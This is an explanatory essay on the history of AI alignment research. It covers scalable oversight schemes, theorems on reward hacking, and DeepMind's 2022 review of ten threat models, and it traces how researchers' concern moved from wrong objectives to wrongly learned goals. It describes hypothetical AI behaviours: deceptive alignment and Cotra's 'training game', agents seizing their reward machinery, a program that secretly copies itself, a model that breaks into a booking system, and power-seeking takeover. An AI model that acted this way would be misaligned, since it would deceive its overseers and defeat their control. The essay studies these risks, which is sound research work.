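Christiano proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines their answers into a better answer than the model could have given alone. To find out whether a 300-page contract contradicts itself, for example, she might have one copy summarize each clause and others compare the summaries in pairs. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model. Amplification assumes that hard questions can be split up this way and that small errors don't build up over the rounds.

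Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person decides which copy won, and training rewards the winner. If one copy claims that a contract is consistent, the other can point to a conflict between clauses 14 and 203, and the judge has to read only those two. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than lying convincingly. But if the judge prefers confident speakers to correct ones, the models will learn to sound confident.

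Recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and others at DeepMind proposed in the same year, extends ordinary training on human feedback. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. People then use these assistants to judge a harder task, and their assisted judgements train the next system. A person assessing a long novel, for instance, could use one assistant to summarize the plot and another to check for contradictions. If an early assistant misses something, people who rely on it will miss it too.

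*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. The researchers used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one. The chain did best at debate, but its estimated chance of success fell as the systems became stronger. The games are simple and the chain's performance was only calculated, so this is rough evidence about real oversight. It does suggest that stronger models can still outmatch judges who are given help.

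### What the theorems on wrong rewards assume

Other researchers tried to prove how much harm a wrong objective can do. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied objectives that leave out some of what the designer cares about. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only the first two in the objective. To represent limited resources, they require the squares of the four quantities to add up to at most 100.

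Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two quantities at 7, so the designer's total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards what it measures, all four quantities reach 5 and the total rises to 20. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1. The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to about 14.1, so it doesn't show when to stop.

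In this example, the damage stops once the omitted quantity reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an omitted quantity can fall far enough, the designer's utility eventually drops below any given level. The result assumes that the system optimizes its objective to the limit, and that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, when each good thing has diminishing returns.

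The system can avoid the damage by leaving the omitted quantities unchanged, though nobody knows how to guarantee this when the list is long and unknown. People can also keep updating the objective to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and lets them make the updates.

Training on human feedback fits this model only partly. Developers usually stop optimizing well before the limit and penalize drift from the starting model. People judge whole answers, so a reward model omits whatever the judges failed to notice, not a list of quantities the developers chose.

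In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe however strongly training optimizes it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy scores the attic alone higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, although the pair is worth twice as much to the owner.

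The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time gets 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the available policies include one policy and every slight adjustment of its probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

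For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if each were a blend of the same two.

Language models sample their words at random, so the discouraging theorem applies to them. But its definition of hackability covers any pair of policies, however bizarre, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues called their definition "arguably too strict" and wrote that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They still concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommended checking any policy trained on one before using it.

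*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what developers care about. Training on a proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. By that standard, light training on human feedback that improves a model isn't hacking, even if the reward model ranks some pairs of policies wrongly.

A small error in the reward can still cause misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward that gives slight credit for a step on the way to a goal. If reaching the goal gives 100 points but then takes the agent out of action for 1,000 steps, the agent averages about 0.1 points per step. If the designer adds 5 points for each step spent at the halfway stage, the agent gets far more reward by staying there forever. The boat that circled for targets was also rewarded for an intermediate step.

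Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, warned of a more drastic failure. People send an agent a large reward when something in the world pleases them, and leave it to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. An agent that reaches this conclusion has a reason to take over the machinery that delivers the reward and keep people away from it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

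Their argument assumes an agent that plans far ahead, forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, and has no strong built-in preference for the intended explanation of its rewards. It also assumes that the agent has enough freedom of action to reach the machinery and can beat anyone who tries to stop it.

A trained network may not work this way, because it need not have any concept of reward, let alone a plan to get more. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen was asked whether such models really optimize reward. The argument fits a system like the diamond guard much better, because that system predicts human approval and searches for ways to get it.

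### Machines that stay unsure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concluded that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he built a general programme on the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. He and his colleagues call this setup an assistance game.

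RLHF also learns from people, but it usually fits a single reward model and then trains a policy as if that model's scores were correct. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a carefully built house of cards. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% probability that clearing the cards away is worth 1 to the owner and a 10% probability that it is worth −20. If it acts on the more likely value, it clears them away, whereas if it accounts for both, it gets an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 for clearing them and asks her first.

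Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who works on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, used to worry that a robot wouldn't know that people value a house of cards. Language models clearly encode such knowledge, and she now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn it into a training objective. She said that asking the model is promising, but that its answer to a moral question can flip when someone rewords the prompt. So developers still learn rewards from human feedback, which is often wrong.

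She described a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's, and the user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. People may also reward whatever feeds an addiction they want to be rid of. Other errors come from what the training data leaves out. A little persuasion may be useful in every training example, so the reward model learns that persuasion is good but not that a lot of it is bad.

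Dragan thought that keeping a system uncertain about its reward would help with that last kind of error, because the system would remain uncertain about the extreme case, which was missing from its data. This uncertainty would not help with feedback that is consistently wrong. A system that learns from behaviour needs some assumption about how behaviour reflects what people want. If it assumes that the addict's choices show what the addict wants, more data will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Russell's programme has this weakness as much as RLHF does.

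Dragan thinks a wrong reward becomes very dangerous only when a model can also pursue it coherently in new situations.

### Does human feedback already select for deception?

Late in 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team published a review of catastrophe scenarios and favoured one in which a system with the wrong goal deliberately deceives people and seeks power. In the comments, a reader asked why such a long story was necessary. He argued that RLHF rewards whatever its judges approve of, so it already selects for actions that fool them, whether or not the model has a plan of its own. He thought the simplest version of the danger led to Christiano's scenario of getting what you measure, which he considered more probable because it required fewer assumptions.

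One of the review's authors, speaking only for himself, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which isn't useful. He argued that a detail is worth adding if it is probably true and suggests what to do. He put the odds at about 20 to 1 in favour of explicit deception being involved in any catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the system knows that its designers wouldn't want what it is doing, they can try to get that knowledge out of it, as in the diamond case. He thought little risk of catastrophe from misalignment would remain if they succeeded.

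The reader doubted that the system would contain the knowledge developers hoped to find. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and training could likewise produce a system that habitually misleads its judges without intending to. The author found this plausible but still thought developers could hope to notice the problem by examining the system. Another participant asked how deception alone could cause a catastrophe if the system had no wish to take over. The reader answered that companies will hand large parts of the economy to AI because it pays, and that competition will then favour the systems that mislead people most profitably.

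Direct evidence supports the reader's premise. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball was not scheming, and as far as anyone knows, neither are chatbots that flatter their users. Dragan cited research from Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere in which RLHF made a model look better to human evaluators while its performance got worse, apparently because its mistakes had become harder to spot. This evidence doesn't show that such errors would add up to a catastrophe. The odds of 20 to 1 are one researcher's guess, given without any measurement of how often either kind of deception occurs.

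## How far had threat models moved by the end of 2022?

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), the DeepMind review that prompted the argument over 20-to-1 odds, is the best single record of what alignment researchers feared at the end of 2022. Members of the company's safety team published it that November with a short summary of their own views. It compares ten threat models by the technical fault each one starts from and how that fault leads to catastrophe.

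### Ten threat models, two causes

The team considered two technical causes of the risks in threat models, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. They defined good feedback strictly, as feedback that rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. If a threat model involves bad feedback on the training data, specification gaming is one of its causes. Goal misgeneralization can also be a cause, with or without bad feedback. Because the definition covers only outputs, rewarding a deceptive model for a good answer counts as good feedback even if the model gave that answer to hide its intentions.

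The team also distinguished two paths to catastrophe. In misaligned power-seeking, a system with the wrong goal gathers power because power helps it pursue that goal. In the other, society comes to depend on many AI systems whose interactions cause harm, and it can't easily stop using them.

Five of the ten threat models combined both causes and ended in power-seeking: Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Christiano's story about systems that seek influence, Ajeya Cotra's account of a model trained on human feedback, Richard Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and a previously unpublished argument by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger each described a route to power-seeking through goal misgeneralization alone.

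The other three rested only on specification gaming. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about agents that take over their own reward also ends in power-seeking. Christiano's story about measurement and one by Andrew Critch involve many interacting systems. The team found no threat model in which goal misgeneralization led to catastrophe through such interactions, and said it would be interesting to see one.

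Specification gaming appears in eight of the ten threat models and goal misgeneralization in seven. The team added that the five models with both causes would still hold if either cause were absent. If that is right, perfect feedback would rule out only three of the ten, and perfect generalization only two.

Shah's argument is an updated version of the paperclip story. He pictured training as a loop that makes a small random change to a network, keeps the change if the network does better on the training task, and repeats this a huge number of times. If the task was hard enough, he expected the loop to find a program that roughly compares plans by their consequences. The program would rate plans by its own measure, which might differ from the one used in training.

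Suppose the program ranks plans by how many paperclips they produce. Printing gibberish forever produces none. Ordering paperclips with the designers' money produces about a million before the designers notice and switch the program off. Doing whatever people want while secretly looking for a way to copy itself to other computers eventually produces an astronomical number, so the program chooses that plan. Bostrom's machine pursued paperclips because someone had given it that task, but in Shah's version the goal can come from training. The DeepMind review noted that the secret plan is much more complicated than the other two, so a program may be less likely to think of it.

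In Critch's story, companies automate management and then engineering, and competition ruins those that don't. Within a few years machines do nearly all the work, goods are very cheap, and even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. This can happen without any system having a secret goal, and it doesn't matter which company automates first, because competition pushes all of them the same way.

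Soares predicted that an AI system would at some point become extremely capable in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that the methods used to align it would stop working at the same time. He argued that training can settle into a coherent structure that makes a system effective, but that this structure does not determine what the system is effective at. The reviewers thought he relied heavily on an analogy with human intelligence and gave little direct argument.

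Hubinger asked whether inductive bias would favour aligned or deceptive models if both behaved identically. A model might learn the intended goal itself, learn to work out what its designers want and do it, or keep a goal of its own and behave well for strategic reasons. Hubinger compared these respectively to Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal, who in this analogy behaves well only to avoid hell. He thought the third kind, the deceptive model, was the most likely, because turning a proxy into a long-term goal takes less change than making a model point reliably at its designers' wishes. The reviewers replied that it was unclear how a proxy would turn into a long-term goal.

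### How firm is the sorting?

The test for good feedback makes specification gaming look more common. The team acknowledged that one wrong label among a huge number would be enough for a case to count as specification gaming, even if the label made no difference to the outcome. Human judges make mistakes, so almost any realistic scenario involving human feedback would qualify.

Some placements are also debatable. The team called Soares's case ambiguous because it might involve specification gaming too. *Cheat sheet of AI x-risk*, a later guide to these scenarios, describes the argument from Cohen and colleagues as more like goal misgeneralization. If both threat models moved accordingly, the group with both causes would still be the largest, with six threat models, while two would have only specification gaming and two only goal misgeneralization.

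The DeepMind researchers then asked which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. Their answer also combined both causes and ended in power-seeking, and the closest existing model was Cotra's. They concluded that researchers agreed more about the sources of risk than their disputes suggested, but still disagreed about how hard alignment was and what would count as a solution.

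One member of the team later wrote that they still endorsed both the categorization and the consensus model, and often used them in talks. They remained uncertain how likely deceptive alignment was to arise in language models, particularly whether these models would become goal-directed enough for it. They suggested adding a newer argument by Soares, that avoiding deception is hard to separate from a system's general capabilities. They would probably have put it under specification gaming, though they saw a case for goal misgeneralization.

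### Six texts in order

The review describes the field at one moment. Comparing some influential texts in the order they appeared helps show how the emphasis on the two causes changed over time.

Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", from September 2020, already treated outer and inner misalignment as two problems. He argued that a reward function shapes a system's motivations through the behaviour it scores, rather than defining them, so even a very good reward function is only one of the tools designers have for influencing those motivations.

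In his 2021 report, Carlsmith was less concerned with where a bad goal comes from. He considered systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them. If such a system has "problematic objectives" of any origin, he expected it by default to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He wrote that it wasn't clear how to solve either outer or inner alignment. He broke the argument into six claims, gave each a probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. The DeepMind team liked this breakdown but complained that he didn't explain how anyone would come to build such systems.

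In December 2021 Neel Nanda, who had just joined Anthropic, published an overview of the field's threat models. He began with the older one, in which people cannot specify their values precisely and a powerful system pursues something slightly different. He presented inner misalignment as a special case of this danger, and Christiano's story about measurement as a separate threat model. Nanda found inner misalignment "incredibly compelling", and it was a major reason he chose to study the insides of neural networks, but no specific account of what a mesa-optimizer would look like convinced him. He also wrote that developers would have to solve both outer and inner alignment, so in his view inner misalignment made the older problem harder but did not replace it.

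In June 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster that includes both causes. He argued that training a system on an objective, even an exact and simple one, doesn't make it pursue that objective in new circumstances, and gave human evolution as his example. He also argued that people who rate a system's outputs make systematic errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their ratings learns the errors too.

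Cotra's July 2022 post explained how one cause could contribute to the other. In its scenario, a company trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of work, taking only basic precautions against a takeover. Alex becomes a skilled planner and develops situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is an AI model, how people trained it and how its evaluators think. It can then play what Cotra called the training game, doing whatever earns its evaluators' approval even where this differs from what they want.

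Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 pieces of work and give a point for each one they approve, but in 20 cases they would approve a convincing falsehood and reject the awkward truth. A model that is always honest earns 980 points, while one that always produces what the evaluators will approve can earn 1,000. In Hubinger's argument, the deceptive model earns only as much reward as the aligned one, but in this example it earns more, so training favours it.

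Cotra didn't commit to whether Alex would ultimately want reward itself or some other goal that training happened to produce. In either case, taking power would help Alex, since people could no longer interfere. The DeepMind team praised her for showing how progress with human feedback on current systems could make developers overconfident.

Ngo wrote the first version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* alone in August 2022, and Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined him for later versions. He described three phases in training a future AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks:

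- In the first phase, the system learns a mix of good and bad goals because its rewards match human preferences imperfectly. Ngo called this a version of reward misspecification. A system that people train to make money on the stock market, for example, might learn to manipulate the market.
- The second phase begins once the system understands its own training. It can then pursue its bad goals while behaving well enough to earn high reward, so deceptive alignment is added to the problem of bad rewards.
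- In the third phase, the system becomes too capable for people to supervise. Its goals generalize to situations outside their control, and it seeks power instead of following their intentions. Ngo connected this phase with goal misgeneralization.

Ngo thought human feedback avoided only the most obvious mistakes. He expected people to notice and penalize most bad behaviour during the first phase. He worried most about goals that earn reward across many different tasks, because these should generalize best. Designers reward some of these goals, such as honesty, on purpose. Others, such as sounding plausible, earn reward because judges are fallible, and others, such as making money, earn it because they are useful almost everywhere.

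He gave a small example of a model adjusting its answer to suit a reviewer. GPT-3 was asked how to answer a reviewer who believed in conspiracy theories and wanted to know the date of the first Moon landing. It chose the reply that nobody had ever landed on the Moon. This shows that a language model can predict what would please a mistaken reviewer, but not that GPT-3 had a goal of its own.

Krakovna commented that the first two phases seemed to correspond to outer and inner alignment. Ngo saw no sharp boundaries between them, and the DeepMind team objected that he hadn't clearly explained why the phases would come in that order.

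| Text | The wrong objective | The wrongly learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2020 | One of two alignment problems | The other alignment problem |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Unsolved, and enough to cause power-seeking | Also unsolved, and also enough |
| Nanda, 2021 | Part of the main case, and the basis of a separate threat model | A special case that he found especially convincing |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Human raters make systematic errors | Even an exact objective may not become the system's goal |
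| Cotra, 2022 | Evaluators' mistakes reward the training game | Alex may end up wanting something other than reward |
| Ngo, 2022 | The main problem in the first phase, and still present in the second | Deceptive alignment in the second phase, misgeneralization in the third |

All of these writers still worried about wrong objectives, but their idea of a wrong objective had changed. The standard example in 2016 was a designer's badly written formula, such as the score in the boat race. In the 2022 texts, the error usually comes from a person who misjudges a piece of work.

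### What 75 researchers thought in 2020

A few well-known texts may not represent the views of the people who work in a field. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

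One scenario in the survey, "Superintelligence", was a single AI system with hostile goals quickly taking over the world. Two came from Christiano's 2019 post. AI systems learn to seek influence in one and pursue goals that are easy to measure in the other. The remaining options were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse of AI, and a category for any other scenario.

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The influence-seeking scenario roughly represents the fear that systems will learn the wrong goals, and the easily measured goals scenario represents the fear of specifying the wrong objectives. These two scenarios therefore had almost equal medians a year after "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared. The superintelligence scenario can't be assigned to either fear, because its description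 leaves out how the system got its hostile goals.

The respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, that distance would have been about 28 points. They also weren't very confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

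The results also depended on who answered. The full results were not public, but Astral Codex Ten's post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported that people in technical work gave somewhat higher probabilities to technical failures, and people in policy to war and misuse. The difference was roughly 15% against 10%, as far as its author could tell from the graphs.

Only one published result concerns change over time. In it, 69% of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. This could mean that they had stopped believing in sudden takeovers by a single machine, but Clarke and colleagues pointed out that they might instead have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

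Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Suppose a researcher once put the total risk from AI at 10%, with 7 points of it from superintelligence, and later added 7 points for scenarios she hadn't considered. Superintelligence's share of the total would fall from 70% to about 41%, even though she thought it as likely as before. The survey also had no question about whether people had changed their minds about wrong objectives or learned goals.

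### Did concern move, or did it grow?

The evidence fits the second reading better. Wrong objectives appear in eight of the ten threat models that DeepMind reviewed and in all six of the texts above. They should have faded from the later threat models if concern had simply moved to learned goals. The survey found the two fears about equal in 2020, and the DeepMind team's own consensus included both causes two years later.

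But the addition was large. The remedies of 2016 to 2018 dealt only with the objective, and by the DeepMind team's account, seven of the ten threat models could still lead to catastrophe even if the feedback were perfect. The emphasis had also moved. In Cotra's and Ngo's accounts, bad feedback starts the trouble, but the catastrophe comes from a system that has its own goals and understands how people are judging it.

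The starting point is harder to measure because nobody applied DeepMind's test to the threat models of 2016. The paperclip machine would clearly count as specification gaming. Arbital's daemons and the system Christiano sketched in 2018 would count at least partly as goal misgeneralization.

The ten threat models are also not independent of one another. DeepMind's team chose the most popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical. Christiano wrote two of them, Shah worked at DeepMind, and Ngo modelled his paper partly on Cotra's. The review would therefore make a shared change of mind among a few influential people look like a change across the whole field.

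The problems prominent people write about also differ from those most researchers work on. At the end of 2022, Leike still described his research as mainly about outer alignment. A count of projects, staff or money spent on each problem might show a smaller change than the essays do.

In the large surveys from before 2019, researchers asked how likely a catastrophic outcome was, but the reported results don't show whether respondents expected it to come from a badly chosen objective or from a goal that the system had learned. The results therefore don't give a baseline for measuring how threat models changed. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014, and Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 in 2016 and 2017.

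## What caused the move?

Two explanations have been proposed for the move. One is that RLHF made the problem of wrong objectives look solvable. The other is that the 2019 theory of learned optimization gave a vague worry a name and a research programme. Both can be partly checked against dates. Researchers may also have changed their general picture of advanced AI for reasons largely unrelated to either.

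### The order of events

- **June 2017:** Christiano, Leike and colleagues train simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons.
- **March 2018:** Christiano describes how a system that learns from human ratings could still acquire wrong goals.
- **Late 2018 to January 2019:** Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, publishes a series of essays on value learning. Some of them question whether advanced AI will maximize a utility function.
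- **June 2019:** Hubinger and colleagues publish their theory of learned optimization.
- **September 2019:** Ziegler and colleagues apply human feedback to a language model, whose summaries mostly copy the source.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-3.
- **September 2020:** Stiennon and colleagues get good summaries from human feedback. In the same month, Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" treats outer and inner misalignment as two problems.
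- **2021:** Langosco and colleagues release the first version of their coin experiment. In December, Nanda's overview of threat models singles out inner misalignment.
- **January to March 2022:** OpenAI makes InstructGPT its default model and publishes the paper about it.
- **July and August 2022:** Cotra and Ngo describe how training on human feedback could end in catastrophe.
- **October and November 2022:** DeepMind researchers publish their examples of goal misgeneralization and their review of threat models. ChatGPT appears at the end of November.

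If the success of RLHF caused the change, concern about learned goals should have grown after RLHF's good results on language tasks, and grown most among the people those results impressed most. If the 2019 theory caused it, concern should have grown from mid-2019, and researchers should have expressed it in the theory's terms. If a broader change of view caused it, researchers should remember changing their minds for other reasons.

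Much of the testimony comes from one online discussion. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* (December 2023), a user called Bird Concept asked for feedback on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment. The replies turned into an argument about what alignment researchers had once predicted.

### Human feedback succeeded too late to start the change

When the theory of learned optimization appeared, the published successes of human feedback were in simulated robotics and Atari games. The first strong result in language came 15 months later, in the same month as Ngo's essay. Nanda's overview appeared a month before OpenAI announced InstructGPT as its default model.

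Even people who worked on these methods had uneven success. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) recalled that most follow-up work to RLHF hadn't gone well with GPT-3. The commenter had expected debate and breaking questions into parts to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was off by about two orders of magnitude.

But researchers can also react to a success they expect. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano recalled that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models. His 2018 sketch fits this recollection, since it takes learning from human ratings for granted and considers what would still go wrong. His confidence in human feedback probably did direct his attention to the problems that would remain, including learned goals. He said his expectation showed in his choice of projects and in discussions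 within OpenAI, but conceded that it was not clear in his public writing.

Christiano's influence also makes the two proposed causes hard to separate. According to AXRP, Hubinger had worked with him on safety theory while interning at OpenAI. Hubinger and his colleagues also thanked Christiano, Leike and Shah for comments on their paper. Some of the people developing human feedback therefore also helped refine the theory of what it would leave unsolved.

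The 2022 texts only partly support the idea that RLHF made wrong objectives look solvable. Cotra and Ngo expected developers to rely on human feedback, but worried about the errors it would leave. Leike was optimistic but kept working mainly on outer alignment, and Christiano turned to the diamond in the vault, which is also a problem about feedback. So two of the people closest to RLHF moved on to harder versions of the problem of specifying objectives, rather than to learned goals.

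Stronger testimony comes from after the period. A commenter on *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* said that in 2019 it had seemed plausible that a model would need something like debate to behave as well as GPT-4, and was surprised that "naive RLHF" with a careful supervisor had been basically enough. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this surprise can't explain what researchers feared in 2022.

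### What the 2019 paper supplied

Hubinger said on AXRP that one aim of the paper was to "create a lot of terminology", which is why it ends with a glossary. Other people soon changed the terms, as he had expected.

In early 2020, Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* summarized the concern as AI systems whose capabilities generalize but whose objectives don't. It reported that some researchers already wanted to discuss this without the "baggage" of the word "optimization". Hubinger mentioned a post by "Vlad", presumably his co-author Vladimir Mikulik, that distinguished robust capabilities from robust objectives. Langosco and colleagues first called their result an "objective robustness failure" and later "goal misgeneralization".

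In December 2019 Matthew Barnett wrote about a network trained in what he called his "Chests and Keys environment". Going to the nearest key would be a good proxy for the reward, so the network could learn to do that without searching through plans. Langosco and colleagues later used mazes of the same kind for their keys-and-chests experiment.

The terms "inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment" spread more widely than "mesa-optimizer", because experimenters kept studying the problem but dropped the requirement that a model search internally. Ngo, Carlsmith and Nanda all wrote about inner alignment, and Redwood Research presented its story filter as progress against deceptive alignment. The DeepMind review sorted threat models without using "mesa-optimizer".

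A shared term is weak evidence that beliefs changed, though. Suppose ten researchers worried about learned goals in 2018, each describing the problem in different words, and all ten wrote "inner alignment" in 2020. A search for the phrase would show a rise from zero to ten, although nobody had become more worried.

Participants' memories may also reflect later ideas. One participant in the LessWrong discussion was in a lab that mostly worked on value learning, and said he hadn't been very excited about that work, partly because of inner alignment. As evidence he cited his 2020 post about a 2018 conversation. The phrase "inner alignment" became standard between those dates, so it is hard to know how much of the post reflects what he thought in 2018.

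The projects researchers chose are better evidence. Nanda's research on the insides of neural networks, Redwood Research's story filter and the experiments on goal misgeneralization all came after the 2019 paper, which gave researchers a definition to test, narrow or reject.

### Doubts about utility maximizers

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an expected utility maximizer chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average number. Early writers on AI risk often argued that any very capable system would behave like this, because a system with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose a machine prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each trade it likes. After three trades, it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. These writers concluded that a powerful system would avoid such losses,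 and so would act as if it had a consistent utility function.

If advanced AI maximizes a function, the outcome depends almost entirely on choosing the right one. This view made a wrong objective look like the central danger.

Shah challenged the argument in his value-learning essays. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his objection that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, a robot that always spins on the spot perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to every history in which it always spins and 0 to all others, but that is no reason to fear it.

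The comment accepts the logic but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argued that pressure to be consistent moves systems towards having goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* gives the example of a creature that doesn't care whether a red ball costs ten blue balls or fifteen. If the creature becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a fixed price, such as twelve blue balls, than to develop a preference for some odd sequence of purchases.

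Shah's doubts came before the theory of learned optimization and the good language results, so they could have made researchers more receptive to both. Once researchers stop assuming that a system will maximize whatever function its designers write, they have to ask what kind of system training will produce. But the same doubts weaken the case for fearing learned goals, because a mesa-optimizer is a system that pursues an objective. Shah's doubts are therefore a better explanation for the decline in talk about utility functions than for the growing worry about what models learn.

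Shah described his own change of mind in the LessWrong discussion. When he entered the field in late 2017, he thought the problem was to construct a utility function for an AI system to optimize, a view he now considers "clearly wrong". He also expected that ordinary deep learning would not lead to general intelligence, because it generalized too poorly. In June 2018, OpenAI Five played Dota 2 well using very simple methods. This surprised him so much that he spent months or longer trying to understand it, and he was still sceptical of deep learning that December.

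By about mid-2019 he was also less worried that human values were fragile, in the sense that an objective missing one small part of them could ruin the result. He thought gradient descent alone would probably lead AI systems to learn features similar to the ones people use. He dated this view by an August 2019 interview, apparently AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. GPT-3 came out nine months later, so it can't have been the source of his view, though it may have convinced others.

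GPT-3 surprised people at MIRI. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quoted MIRI's Rob Bensinger as saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, a machine that understood English would already be almost able to take over, so designers could not use that understanding to specify its goals. GPT-3 undermined that assumption, and so made goals look easier to specify before InstructGPT existed, because of pretraining rather than human feedback.

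A later critic argued in *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* that much concern about AI catastrophe dates from a time when it was far harder to imagine general intelligence as anything but some kind of utility maximizer. By 2021, Shah was defining misalignment without that assumption. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, he described it as a system competently doing something its designers did not intend, which covers both a wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal.

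### The quarrel over what people had predicted

Barnett started the most heated part of the LessWrong discussion. He argued that failures predicted in older texts had not happened, and that people now played this down. His example was a 2019 blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that break things because their reward leaves out what people want to keep intact. Shah and Krasheninnikov stated explicitly that the post was not about distribution shift. Barnett imagined someone building a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned well, broke nothing and let its owner switch it off. By the post's standards, he wrote, this would solve a substantial part of the problem, but he expected many people to reply that they had never thought this part was hard.

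Several people did say something close to that. Christiano wrote that he had long expected AI systems to be good at predicting which behaviour people would rate highly. His main fears were systems too clever for people to understand and systems that behaved well until they could safely misbehave. Wei Dai pointed to an earlier discussion in which another researcher had doubted that a method for keeping robots from breaking vases would help to align a superintelligence. He also noted that a 2019 list of about 30 sources of AI risk gave this problem only part of one entry. Barnett replied that it was the third entry.

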